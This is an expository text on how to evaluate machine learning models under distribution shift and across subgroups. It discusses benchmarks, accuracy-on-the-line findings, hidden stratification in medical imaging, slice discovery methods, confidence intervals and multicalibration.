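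ImageNet-C adds computer-generated damage, such as noise, blur or fog, to existing test images. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of damage to a set of small images. The correct label stays the same, so anyone can compare a model's answers on the same picture with and without fog. Real fog also changes the light, the traffic and what people choose to photograph, but these benchmarks don't simulate those changes.

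*WILDS* (2021) collects ten datasets with shifts from real applications. In one, Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training images. In another, iWildCam, they identify animals photographed by cameras in new locations. In a third, FMoW, they are trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and scored by their accuracy in the region of the world where it is lowest. These shifts are the closest to those in deployment, but several things change at once. A new hospital has its own stains, scanners and patients, and a drop in accuracy does not show which of them caused it.

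DomainBed contains seven image datasets, each divided into groups called domains. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and a model might be trained on the first three and tested on the sketches. Most of the datasets have mainly diversity shift, but ColoredMNIST, which has handwritten digits in misleading colours, was built to have correlation shift.

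Tabular data (rows of numbers and categories, as in plant records or loan applications) have received much less attention, although Dimitriadis and colleagues call them the most common kind of data in practice. TableShift has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks with real shifts. WhyShift, another tabular collection, focuses on conditional shift.

Dimitriadis and colleagues created diversity shifts in 40 regression datasets. They used an evolutionary search to look for a compact region in the interior of each dataset on which trained models did badly, and held that region out. On these splits, their model, a sum of smooth functions of one or two inputs each, lost less performance than LightGBM, a widely used tree ensemble (p = 0.006). But the held-out cases have training data on every side, so the result is weak evidence about how the models would perform on a day hotter than any on record.

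### Ordinary training and the choice of model

Before 2020, researchers had proposed many training methods to help models work in new domains. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, looks for features from which the same predictor works best in every training domain. The published gains were hard to compare because the experiments used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to run nine algorithms under the same conditions. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best results on all seven datasets. Since then, new methods have had to beat a well-tuned ordinary model.

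Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared three common rules for choosing the final model: validating on held-out data from the training domains, on an entire held-out training domain, or on the test domain itself. They argued that a method without such a rule is incomplete. Validating on the test domain uses information that nobody would have before deployment.

The rule for selecting a model can change the reported result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one training run produces a model with 95% accuracy on the training domains and 70% on a new domain. A second run of the same method produces 92% and 80%. An analyst who validates on the training domains keeps the first model and reports 70%, while one who selects by accuracy on the new domain keeps the second and reports 80%. If researchers use the new domain to select their own method's model but the training domains to select the baseline's,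 they can report a ten-point gain that comes entirely from the selection.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not cover pretrained weights, which is another gap in the DomainBed protocol. Many entries start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so when the "unseen" domain consists of photographs, the network has already been trained on many photographs.

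### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on an ordinary one. For many shifts the points fell close to a straight line after a rescaling:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Take a = 1 and b = −0.7 as an illustration. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy then has about 72% on the shifted set, and one with 95% has about 83%. Five points of ordinary accuracy bring eleven points under shift.

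R² is the share of the variation between models for which the line accounts:

| Training data | Shifted test set | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| FMoW, 2002–2013 | FMoW, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
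| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

When Miller and colleagues varied the settings, the length of training or the number of training examples, the models moved along the line and rarely off it. For shifts of this kind, anyone choosing between models can take the one with the best score on the ordinary test set. Accuracy can still drop a lot, however, and finding a and b normally requires labelled cases from the shifted distribution. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate them without labels, which the later section on batches of data covers.

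### Shifts that break the line

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The correlation was weaker for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a trade-off within that scatter. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starts, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy at the training hospitals rose. The trend became much clearer when they added models trained to rely on different features. It vanished when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the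 ordinary models retrained for ten passes, which is close to how earlier studies had compared models.

Four of the five other datasets tested showed an inverse correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy after the shift. One of the five has models sort the abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 subjects, with training and test abstracts from different periods. Another, Waterbirds, is artificial and reverses the link between birds and backgrounds. On data like these, an analyst who keeps the model with the best ordinary accuracy will throw away the models that do best after the shift.

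*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can also be enough to turn the correlation negative. Larger datasets did not fix this in the paper's experiments.

### Whether these benchmarks test what people use them for

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Many researchers use these benchmarks to test whether a method stops models from relying on misleading correlations. If such a correlation failed in the shifted test set, the models that exploit it most would gain ordinary accuracy and lose shifted accuracy, so the two would not rise together. A strong rising line therefore suggests that the correlation still holds in the test set. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under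 which a shift does expose this reliance, and show that the line disappears under those conditions. They found the line in most of the leading datasets they audited.

This offers a less comforting explanation for the success of ordinary training on DomainBed. The specialised methods may have had little to correct.

Stanford HAI illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the images show a chest tube, which a doctor inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on these images but miss untreated patients. Testing it on a second hospital's archive might not reveal the fault, since doctors there insert tubes too. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, which are outside events, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations.

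The word "misspecified" is fair only for that purpose. The line is useful for predicting how models will rank after a mild shift like that of ImageNetV2. The audit also depends on which models are plotted, as the Camelyon17 trade-off showed.

Accuracy on a whole shifted test set can also correlate with ordinary accuracy when accuracy on most of its cases does not. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted test cases each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of a given size on which the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy is as low as possible. They searched with some models and measured the correlation on others, so the subsets do not merely reflect chance errors by the models used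 in the search.

| Shifted test set | Cases | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Wildlife at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full set but −0.60 over the 55,000 cases, which make up about 77% of the total. Both can be true because a large change in the remaining cases can outweigh a small change in the 77%. Suppose a model with higher accuracy on ordinary data lowers accuracy on the 77% from 80% to 78% and raises it on the other 23% from 50% to 70%. Overall accuracy then rises from 73% to 76%, even though it falls slightly for the larger group.

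The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero in the cases that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty does not explain the pattern. Picking the cases farthest from the training data, measured in an image-text model's internal representation, did not find the problem cases either. The distance check from the previous section can therefore miss a correlation shift.

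OODSelect looks for the worst subset of a given size, and real deployments may not resemble it. The known attributes of the X-ray subset are also close to those of the full set, so a hospital would struggle to tell whether its patients resemble the subset. For example, 68% of the subset's cases have a label for certain other conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% overall. In the conference version of the abstract, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write only that the line "can be" an artefact of pooling different cases, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

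### What out-of-distribution means for models trained on web images

ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C were designed to test models trained on ImageNet. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs gathered from the internet. Sketches and foggy photographs may be common in that training data, so they may not be out-of-distribution inputs for CLIP.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether CLIP does well on out-of-distribution benchmarks mainly because its training data contains similar images. They pruned LAION, a public collection of web images, until its images were no closer to the benchmark images than ImageNet's training images are, then trained CLIP models on the remaining data. These models did worse on some benchmarks than models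 trained without pruning but still did well overall, so near-copies of the test images cannot fully explain CLIP's performance. The pruned data still contained many sketches, paintings and odd views, making it far more varied than ImageNet.

Few people can repeat that experiment, because the developers of most current models do not publish their training data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they tested image-text models on the OODSelect subsets. Accuracy on ordinary and shifted data again rose together, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They do not call this robustness, because the models may have trained on all of these public images or on none of them. In either case, the split into familiar and shifted data would not separate images a model had trained on from images it had not.

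Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, try to define OOD without access to the training data. They count an object in an image as OOD if it has little to do with the main content of the scene or appears in an unusual form. To find such objects, they took labelled images from two general photo collections, COCO and LVIS, and two driving collections, nuScenes and Cityscapes. Two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each image matched the name of an object in it. A model flagged an image-name pair if the score was below 0.05 or if some other name scored higher. Pairs flagged by only one model went into a simple set, OOD-S, and pairs flagged by both went into a hard set, OOD-H. People then checked samples by hand.

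The final benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. Each pair leads to two questions with opposite answers, whether the image contains the object and whether it does not, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50%. Lin and colleagues tested ten models. The table gives the accuracy of seven of them, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary pairs | OOD-S | OOD-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
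| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

All ten models lost between 21 and 34 points of accuracy from the ordinary pairs to OOD-H. Most also lost accuracy between OOD-S and OOD-H, but Qwen2.5-VL did better on OOD-H, which is supposed to be harder. In many of the errors, the model missed an object that was present. The share of questions with the correct answer "yes" that GPT-4o answered correctly fell from 96% to 71%, which would matter a great deal if the missed object were a pedestrian. These models are several generations old, so the scores do not describe current ones.

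The prompt also had a large effect on accuracy. When Lin and colleagues asked the models for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini's accuracy on OOD-H rose by ten points, while GPT-4o's accuracy on the ordinary pairs fell by fourteen.

The flagged pairs are less clearly out-of-distribution for the models under test. The selection picks out objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 fail to recognise, but an object that was common in training can still be hard to recognise if it is small or half hidden. LLaVA-NeXT uses a version of CLIP to process its images, so it may fail to recognise the same objects. In a check on COCO images, replacing the two scoring models with others changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points, but the replacements also work by matching images with text.

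For models with open training data, Lin and colleagues report that 49 of 50 had negligible overlap, with a 5% limit, with pairs selected in the same way. For closed models, they infer OOD status from the drop in accuracy, which is circular because any set of hard questions would produce a drop. OODBench is better evidence about objects that are easy to overlook than about regimes missing from the training data.

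### Deciding whether a published score applies

Suppose a hospital is considering a chest X-ray model whose developers report 85% average accuracy at four hospitals that supplied no training data. The hospital can check the claim in four steps.

1. **Match the kind of shift.** List how the hospital's cases will differ from the training data, and decide for each difference whether it brings new inputs or breaks a correlation. If the main difference is a new scanner, results from other hospitals with other scanners are relevant. If the hospital wants to screen patients before treatment and the benchmark images mostly show treated patients, the score is no evidence that the model can do without the chest tube. The hospital then needs labelled images of untreated patients, and a higher score on the same benchmark is no substitute.

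2. **Check the overlap with pretraining data.** Find out what the model learned from before its final training, and whether the test images were public at that time. If the developers can't rule out an overlap, treat the 85% as an ordinary test score. The corresponding problem for language models comes up in a later section.

3. **Check how the developers chose the model.** A score is too optimistic if they compared many versions on the four test hospitals and reported the best. If they chose by accuracy at the training hospitals, the score is honest, but on a dataset like Camelyon17 they may have passed over a better model. It also matters whether they gave the baseline the same amount of tuning.

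4. **Read the score for each site.** Accuracies of 86%, 85%, 85% and 84% average 85%, and so do 96%, 95%, 94% and 55%. The second model has failed at one hospital in four, and the developers need to explain why before anyone relies on the average.

The spread also depends on what the training sites had in common. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that, on ColoredMNIST, standard methods had high accuracy in two domains and poor accuracy in a third, where the colours were reversed. Adding another domain with reversed colours brought the worst accuracy much closer to the median. A small spread is therefore reassuring only if the sites differ from one another in the same way that the new site will differ from them.

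Even if a model's accuracy varies little across four hospitals, it can still do badly at a fifth. If the new hospital is like a random draw from the same population of hospitals, each of the five is equally likely to have the lowest accuracy, so the new one has a 1 in 5 chance of falling below all four published scores. With n published hospitals the chance is 1/(n + 1), so it takes 19 to bring it down to 5%.

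## Validating a model subgroup by subgroup

An average score can also hide failures within a single hospital's or plant's records. To find them, an analyst divides the test cases into groups and scores the model on each group. This needs no retraining and works on a random split as well as on a held-out regime, but it does need sensible groups and enough labelled cases in each.

### Choosing the groups

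The analyst should write down the list of groups before seeing any results. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 20 groups when taken one at a time and another 180 when taken in pairs. Searching through all of them after scoring the model will almost certainly turn up a group that looks bad by luck. An analyst who wants a good result can also find a division in which every group looks fine.

Most useful groups come from one of four considerations:

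| Reason for the group | Chest X-rays | Power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors there do the most harm | Untreated patients | Hours when demand is close to capacity |
| A different mechanism is at work | Different forms of one disease | Hours when the cooling system is at its limit |
| The data come from a different source | Hospital, scanner, angle of view | Site, make of sensor |
| The cases lie further along the shift variable | Age bands | Temperature bands up to the record |

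Comparing accuracy across bands of the shift variable is more informative than looking at each band alone. If accuracy falls from 96% to 95%, 92% and 86% over four successive temperature bands, it may fall further in the next band, for which there are no data.

The analyst also has to choose which errors to count. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied chest X-ray models that might be used to screen patients. The worst error in screening is to send a sick person home, so for each disease they compared the false-negative rate (the share of patients with the disease whom the model misses) between groups. For the label "No Finding" they compared the false-positive rate, because a false positive for that label means calling a sick patient healthy.

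That choice determines which cases count towards the sample size. Yang and colleagues' main test set has about 53,600 images, of which about 800 show Asian women. Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, appears in 3.4% of all images. If it is equally common among Asian women, only about 27 of their 800 images show pneumothorax and can therefore count towards their false-negative rate. If the model detected 22 of those 27 cases, the 95% interval for its true detection rate would run from 63% to 92%. Yang and colleagues restricted their main comparisons to groups with enough images, so their comparison by race covers White and Black patients.

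### The interval for one group

The Wilson interval is a good default for a proportion. It contains every true accuracy p that the observed accuracy p̂ on n cases does not rule out, that is, every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for p gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), has zero width when a model gets every case right. For 60 correct out of 60, it runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 94% to 100%.

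Suppose a model gets 1,900 of 2,000 test cases right, an accuracy of 95% with an interval from 94.0% to 95.9%. In one group of 60 cases it gets 48 right, an accuracy of 80% with a Wilson interval from 68% to 88%. The model is clearly less accurate on this group than overall. It is right on 95.5% of the other 1,940 cases, so the weak group lowers overall accuracy by only half a point. Even if the model had failed on all 60, its overall accuracy would still have been 92.6%.

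The formula assumes independent cases. Suppose the 60 X-rays come from 20 patients with three images each, and errors on images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. After the correction from the section on held-out tests, they count as about 30 independent cases, and the interval for 80% widens to roughly 63% to 90%.

### Many groups at once

Now suppose that a model has a true accuracy of 95% in each of 20 groups of 60 cases. In any one group, the chance of 53 or fewer correct answers is about 3%. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 20 groups is

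1 − (1 − 0.0297)²⁰ ≈ 45%.

An analyst who looks only at the worst group will therefore often see an accuracy of 88% or less when nothing is wrong. The 95% Wilson interval for 53 out of 60 runs from 78% to 94%, so it excludes the true value and makes the problem look real.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of groups. With 20 groups, each interval must have a confidence level of 99.75% instead of 95%, which raises z from 1.96 to 3.02.

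| Correct out of 60 | 95% interval | Corrected for 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 78% to 94% | 71% to 96% |
| 48 | 68% to 88% | 61% to 91% |

The corrected interval for the group with 53 correct includes 95%, so the false alarm disappears. The group with 48 correct still stands out, as it should, because if all 20 groups were equally good, the chance of any of them scoring 48 or lower would be less than one in a thousand.

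The correction makes real problems harder to detect. Take a group whose true accuracy is 85%, with three times the error rate of the rest. With 60 cases, the uncorrected interval falls wholly below 95% about 82% of the time, but the corrected one does so only about 56%. The analyst can set the minimum sample size by deciding what accuracy would be unacceptable, how many groups to test and how often the test should catch a bad group. For a true accuracy of 85% against a target of 95%, with 20 groups and an 80% chance of detection, the minimum is about 90 cases per group.

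When missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm, it makes sense to use both the uncorrected and corrected intervals. Failing the uncorrected test is a reason to collect more cases from a group. We can claim that the model is worse for that group only if it also fails the corrected test or fails again on the new cases. Testing fewer groups also helps, since with five groups each corrected interval needs a confidence level of only 99%.

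The final report should give the worst group's score beside the average, along with the number of cases in that group and the score's uncertainty interval. It should also list the groups that fell short of the minimum sample size, with their raw counts, because a reader who doesn't see them will assume they passed. Reports on prediction intervals should do the same, with coverage in place of accuracy.

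### Partial pooling for small groups

Merging small groups produces larger samples but mixes cases that the analyst had a reason to separate. Partial pooling keeps the groups apart and moves each one's estimate towards the overall mean, by an amount that depends on its size. For a group with n cases, k of them correct, a simple version is

estimate = (k + mμ) / (n + m),

where μ is the average accuracy over all groups and m is the weight of that average, expressed as a number of cases. The value of m depends on how much the groups' true accuracies vary. In the standard model for this problem (the beta-binomial), their variance is μ(1 − μ)/(m + 1), so with μ = 95% a value of m = 40 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.4 points between groups. The analyst estimates this spread from the data after allowing for chance variation within each group.

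| Correct | Raw accuracy | Partially pooled, with μ = 95% and m = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 480 of 600 | 80% | 81% |
| 48 of 60 | 80% | 86% |
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 89% |
| 0 of 6 | 0% | 83% |
| 0 of 0 | None | 95% |

Across many groups, the pooled estimates are closer to the truth on average than the raw ones, because most extreme scores in small groups are partly luck. But the method assumes that a small group is probably like the others. If the model always fails on a rare type of fault, and there are only six cases of it, the pooled estimate of its accuracy on that type is still 83%. A group with no cases is given the overall average.

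The analyst should print the raw counts next to the pooled estimates. If there is a physical or clinical reason to expect a group to differ, the analyst can leave it unpooled or pool it only with groups to which the same reason applies, such as other hospitals with the same scanner.

### Groups that no label records

An analyst can only form groups from attributes in the records. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for data that contain distinct groups of cases with no label to distinguish them.

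Their best-known example is the link between chest tubes (chest drains) and collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) mentioned in the previous section. They examined a model that reproduced a prominent published result on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The labels did not record drains, so the radiologist marked which pneumothorax patients in the test set had one.

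Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then compared the model's AUC for the two groups. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published result. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so most of the test measured how well the model recognised patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worst on untreated pneumothoraces, which can be fatal. The three AUCs are not exactly consistent. If they were all calculated with the same negative images, the overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 ≈ 0.91. But the gap between the groups is much larger than that discrepancy.

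Two other datasets had no misleading object in the images. A hip-fracture model had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of fractures, but only about 90% of the subtle ones. The test included only 38 subtle fractures, so the interval around that 90% runs from about 76% to 96%, and the size of the loss is uncertain. On X-rays of arms and hands, a model that separated normal from abnormal images had an AUC of 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease.

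Hidden groups can be large, and degenerative disease made up 43% of the abnormal images in that collection. The original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, so wrong labels probably harmed both the model's training and the measurement of its performance. When a model performs badly on one group, the analyst should check a sample of that group's labels before blaming the model.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe two ways for people to look for hidden groups. Experts can list clinically important variants in advance and label the test set for each one. This is more systematic but laborious, and it misses any variant the experts did not think of. An expert can also look through the model's errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did here. This takes less work but depends on someone noticing the pattern, and a rare variant may produce too few errors to form a visible one.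 *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which concerns medical imaging without complete records, notes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the attributes developers have available.

### Searching for hidden groups by clustering

Slice discovery automates part of the search. A slice is a set of cases that have something recognisable in common and on which the model does unusually badly. Most methods follow the same steps:

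1. Turn each test case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which similar cases lie close together. The embedding can come from a late layer of the model under test or from a separate model such as CLIP.
2. Reduce the number of dimensions, if necessary, to make clustering easier.
3. Cluster the cases, often using the model's errors or confidence together with the embedding.
4. Rank the clusters by how badly the model does on them, and show the worst ones to a person, who decides whether the cases have anything in common.

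Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version, grouping the test images of one class into two to five clusters by the model's internal features and looking for a pair of clusters that were far apart and had very different error rates. This worked on the pneumothorax images, where 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. The clusters hardly separated the known groups on the arm and hand X-rays. For example, images with metal implants made up 26% of one cluster and 29% of the other.

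Later methods refine these steps. *CASPER* (2026) summarises Domino, one of the most widely used. Domino fits a mixture model that uses both errors and CLIP-style embeddings, then describes each cluster in words by comparing it with a list of candidate phrases.

The error rate inside a discovered cluster can be much higher than that of the group it seems to represent. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors may return exactly the other 10%, and someone looking at that cluster would conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people. The description of a cluster is therefore only a hypothesis. To test it, the analyst collects new cases that fit the description, whether or not the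 model gets them right, and computes the accuracy and interval as for any other group. If new cases are too expensive, the analyst can search for clusters in one half of the test set and test the hypothesis on the other.

### How often slice discovery succeeds

Nobody knows all the weaknesses of a real model, so researchers usually create some on purpose. Plumb and colleagues generated images of simple shapes and trained networks to detect whether an image contained a square. They chose one to three groups of images, such as those with both a square and a large blue circle, and mislabeled every training image in them. They confirmed that each network failed on almost all images in these groups and was right on 99% of the others.

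Plumb and colleagues gave four methods the test images with squares and let each method return up to ten clusters. A group counted as found if the clusters with at least 80% of their images in the group together contained at least 80% of the group's images. They repeated the experiment on photographs from COCO, with target groups such as zebras or elephants with people, and lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder.

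| Method | Groups found, simple shapes | False discoveries, simple shapes | Groups found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Even with the looser thresholds, the best method found fewer than half of the planted groups in photographs. The photographs have no false-discovery rate because a cluster outside the planted groups might be a real weakness. PlaneSpot is Plumb and colleagues' own method.

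Many of the failures occurred because a method merged several weak groups into one cluster. All four methods did worse when the network had more weak groups. On photographs, they all also did worse when a group was more specific, such as elephants with people rather than all zebras. Analysts most need help in these conditions. The results on shapes depended on settings that Plumb and colleagues tuned using the known weak groups, which is impossible on a real model.

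Newer evaluations rank the methods differently. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tested them on dcbench, a public collection of 886 test problems built from photographs. The paper's new method, MCSD, had the highest precision, usually followed by Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot, in that order. PlaneSpot fell from first place to last. According to Plumb and colleagues, benchmarks of this kind plant a single weak group in each model, and they found PlaneSpot strongest when there were several. This may partly explain the drop.

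Most papers now report a different measure, precision at ten, which *CB-SLICE* (2026) defines as follows. Each discovered slice is represented by the ten cases that most clearly belong to it. The score for a planted group is the largest share of any slice's ten cases that fall in the group, and the method's score is the average over the planted groups. A method can get a perfect score after finding only ten members of a group of a thousand. Those ten are enough to give a person a hint, but they do not show how large the group is or how badly the model does on it.

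According to *GH-ESD* (2025), few papers measure how much of each group a method recovers because the result depends on the rule for matching the method's groups to the benchmark's. For example, a method may return "vehicles at night" where the benchmark has separate groups for cars and lorries at night. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that the field has no standard evaluation and that error slices have no ground truth. It also found that correcting one slice often improved the model on overlapping slices, so the number of slices does not show how many separate faults the model has.

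None of these numbers estimates how often slice discovery finds the natural weaknesses of a working model. Planted groups have a clear definition and, in Plumb and colleagues' experiments, wrong training labels, while natural weaknesses may have neither. An argument in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that some natural weaknesses may be especially hard to find. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how a machine records an image. If such a difference still lowers accuracy, the affected images may be scattered throughout the embedding, where clustering cannot group them. It may help to use an embedding from another model or measurements of the raw signal, and to record the machine and its settings for every image.

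If slice discovery finds no group on which the model performs poorly, that is therefore weak evidence that no such group exists. The strongest reason to use it is that it takes little effort and sometimes reveals a group that the analyst can then test properly.

### Whether subgroup results carry over to another site

Yang and colleagues tested whether a gap between groups that developers have removed from a model reappears when the model is used at other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, varying the disease, the training method and the settings. Some methods gave more weight to under-represented groups, and others tried to remove information about age, sex or race from the network's internal features. They then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

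At the training site, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had false-negative rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several correction methods closed that gap there with little loss of AUC.

The models with the best overall AUC in Boston also tended to have the best AUC at the other sites, but the gaps between groups were much less predictable. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation, across models, between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere for 16 combinations of a disease and a patient attribute. For age and fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.98, so models with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative,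 and another three were positive but below 0.5.

One model shows how a gap can appear. Yang and colleagues trained it on CheXpert, a Californian collection, to recognise X-rays with no finding. There, its false-positive rates for women and men were almost identical. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. A gap at a new site therefore depends both on the gap at the old site and on how much the shift affects each group:

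new gap = old gap + (change for group A − change for group B).

Validation at the old site measures only the old gap. The new hospital has to estimate the changes from its own labelled cases.

A developer with no data from the new site can still choose between models. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules over 42 combinations of external dataset, disease and attribute. On average, choosing the model whose internal features revealed least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps between groups at other sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the training site. They add that such a model is not always desirable, because attributes such as sex can have a real causal effect on a disease. A small gap can also mean the model has become worse for everyone, so the error rates for each group matter more than the difference between them.

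The evidence on race is limited because only two of the datasets, the Boston and Californian ones, recorded it. The results by race from each can be checked against just one other site.

Broader evidence on how models perform at new sites is mostly about overall scores. A systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found specificity (the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears) up to 24% lower at external sites, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. A hospital can't tell from these figures which of its patients would get less accurate results.

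### Multicalibration

Instead of checking a fixed list of groups after training, a developer can require the model's probabilities to be right within every group in a large collection. A model is calibrated if, among all cases to which it gives a probability of 20%, about 20% have the outcome. It is multicalibrated for a collection of groups 𝒞 if this also holds inside each group. For every group S in 𝒞 and every predicted value v,

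|E[Y − v ∣ f(X) = v, X ∈ S]| ≤ α,

where f(X) is the predicted probability, Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, and α is a small tolerance. The groups can overlap, and 𝒞 can contain groups that nobody has named, such as every group that a short decision tree can define from the inputs.

The usual training procedure starts with any model and searches for a group and a predicted value where the average error exceeds α. It shifts those predictions by the average error, b, then searches again. If those predictions make up a share π of the data, the shift lowers the mean squared error by πb². The mean squared error cannot fall below zero, so the procedure stops after a limited number of shifts if it ignores groups below some minimum share.

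An example shows why multicalibration helps under shift. At one clinic, a model predicts a 20% risk of a disease for a group of patients, two thirds of whom are young. In this group, 10% of the young patients and 40% of the old ones have the disease, so the prediction is right on average. At a second clinic, the rates within each age group are the same, but only one third of the patients given a 20% risk are young. The true rate there is 10%/3 + 2 × 40%/3 = 30%, so the prediction is ten percentage points too low. A model multicalibrated by age would have predicted 10% for the young patients and 40% for the old ones at the first clinic. At the second clinic, its predictions would average 30% without retraining.

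The general argument uses the density ratio w(x) from the first section. Under covariate shift, the average error in deployment is

E_Q[Y − f(X)] = E_P[w(X)(Y − f(X))].

In the example, w is 1/2 for young patients and 2 for old ones. Multicalibration keeps the right-hand side small whenever w is close to some combination of the groups in 𝒞, even if the developer doesn't know in advance which such shift will occur. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a version of this result with an additional error term for the distance between w and the nearest combination. It also cites studies by Kim and colleagues (2022) and by Ye and Li (2025) in which multicalibrated models did as well as, and often better than, estimators that reweight the data for a known target.

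The guarantee has several limits:

- It concerns average errors, not accuracy on individual cases. A model that gives every patient in a group the group's average risk can be multicalibrated for those groups and still be useless for deciding whom to treat.
- It needs enough data in each combination of group and predicted value. Twenty groups and ten ranges of predicted probability give 200 combinations, and a group of 60 cases leaves an average of six in each.
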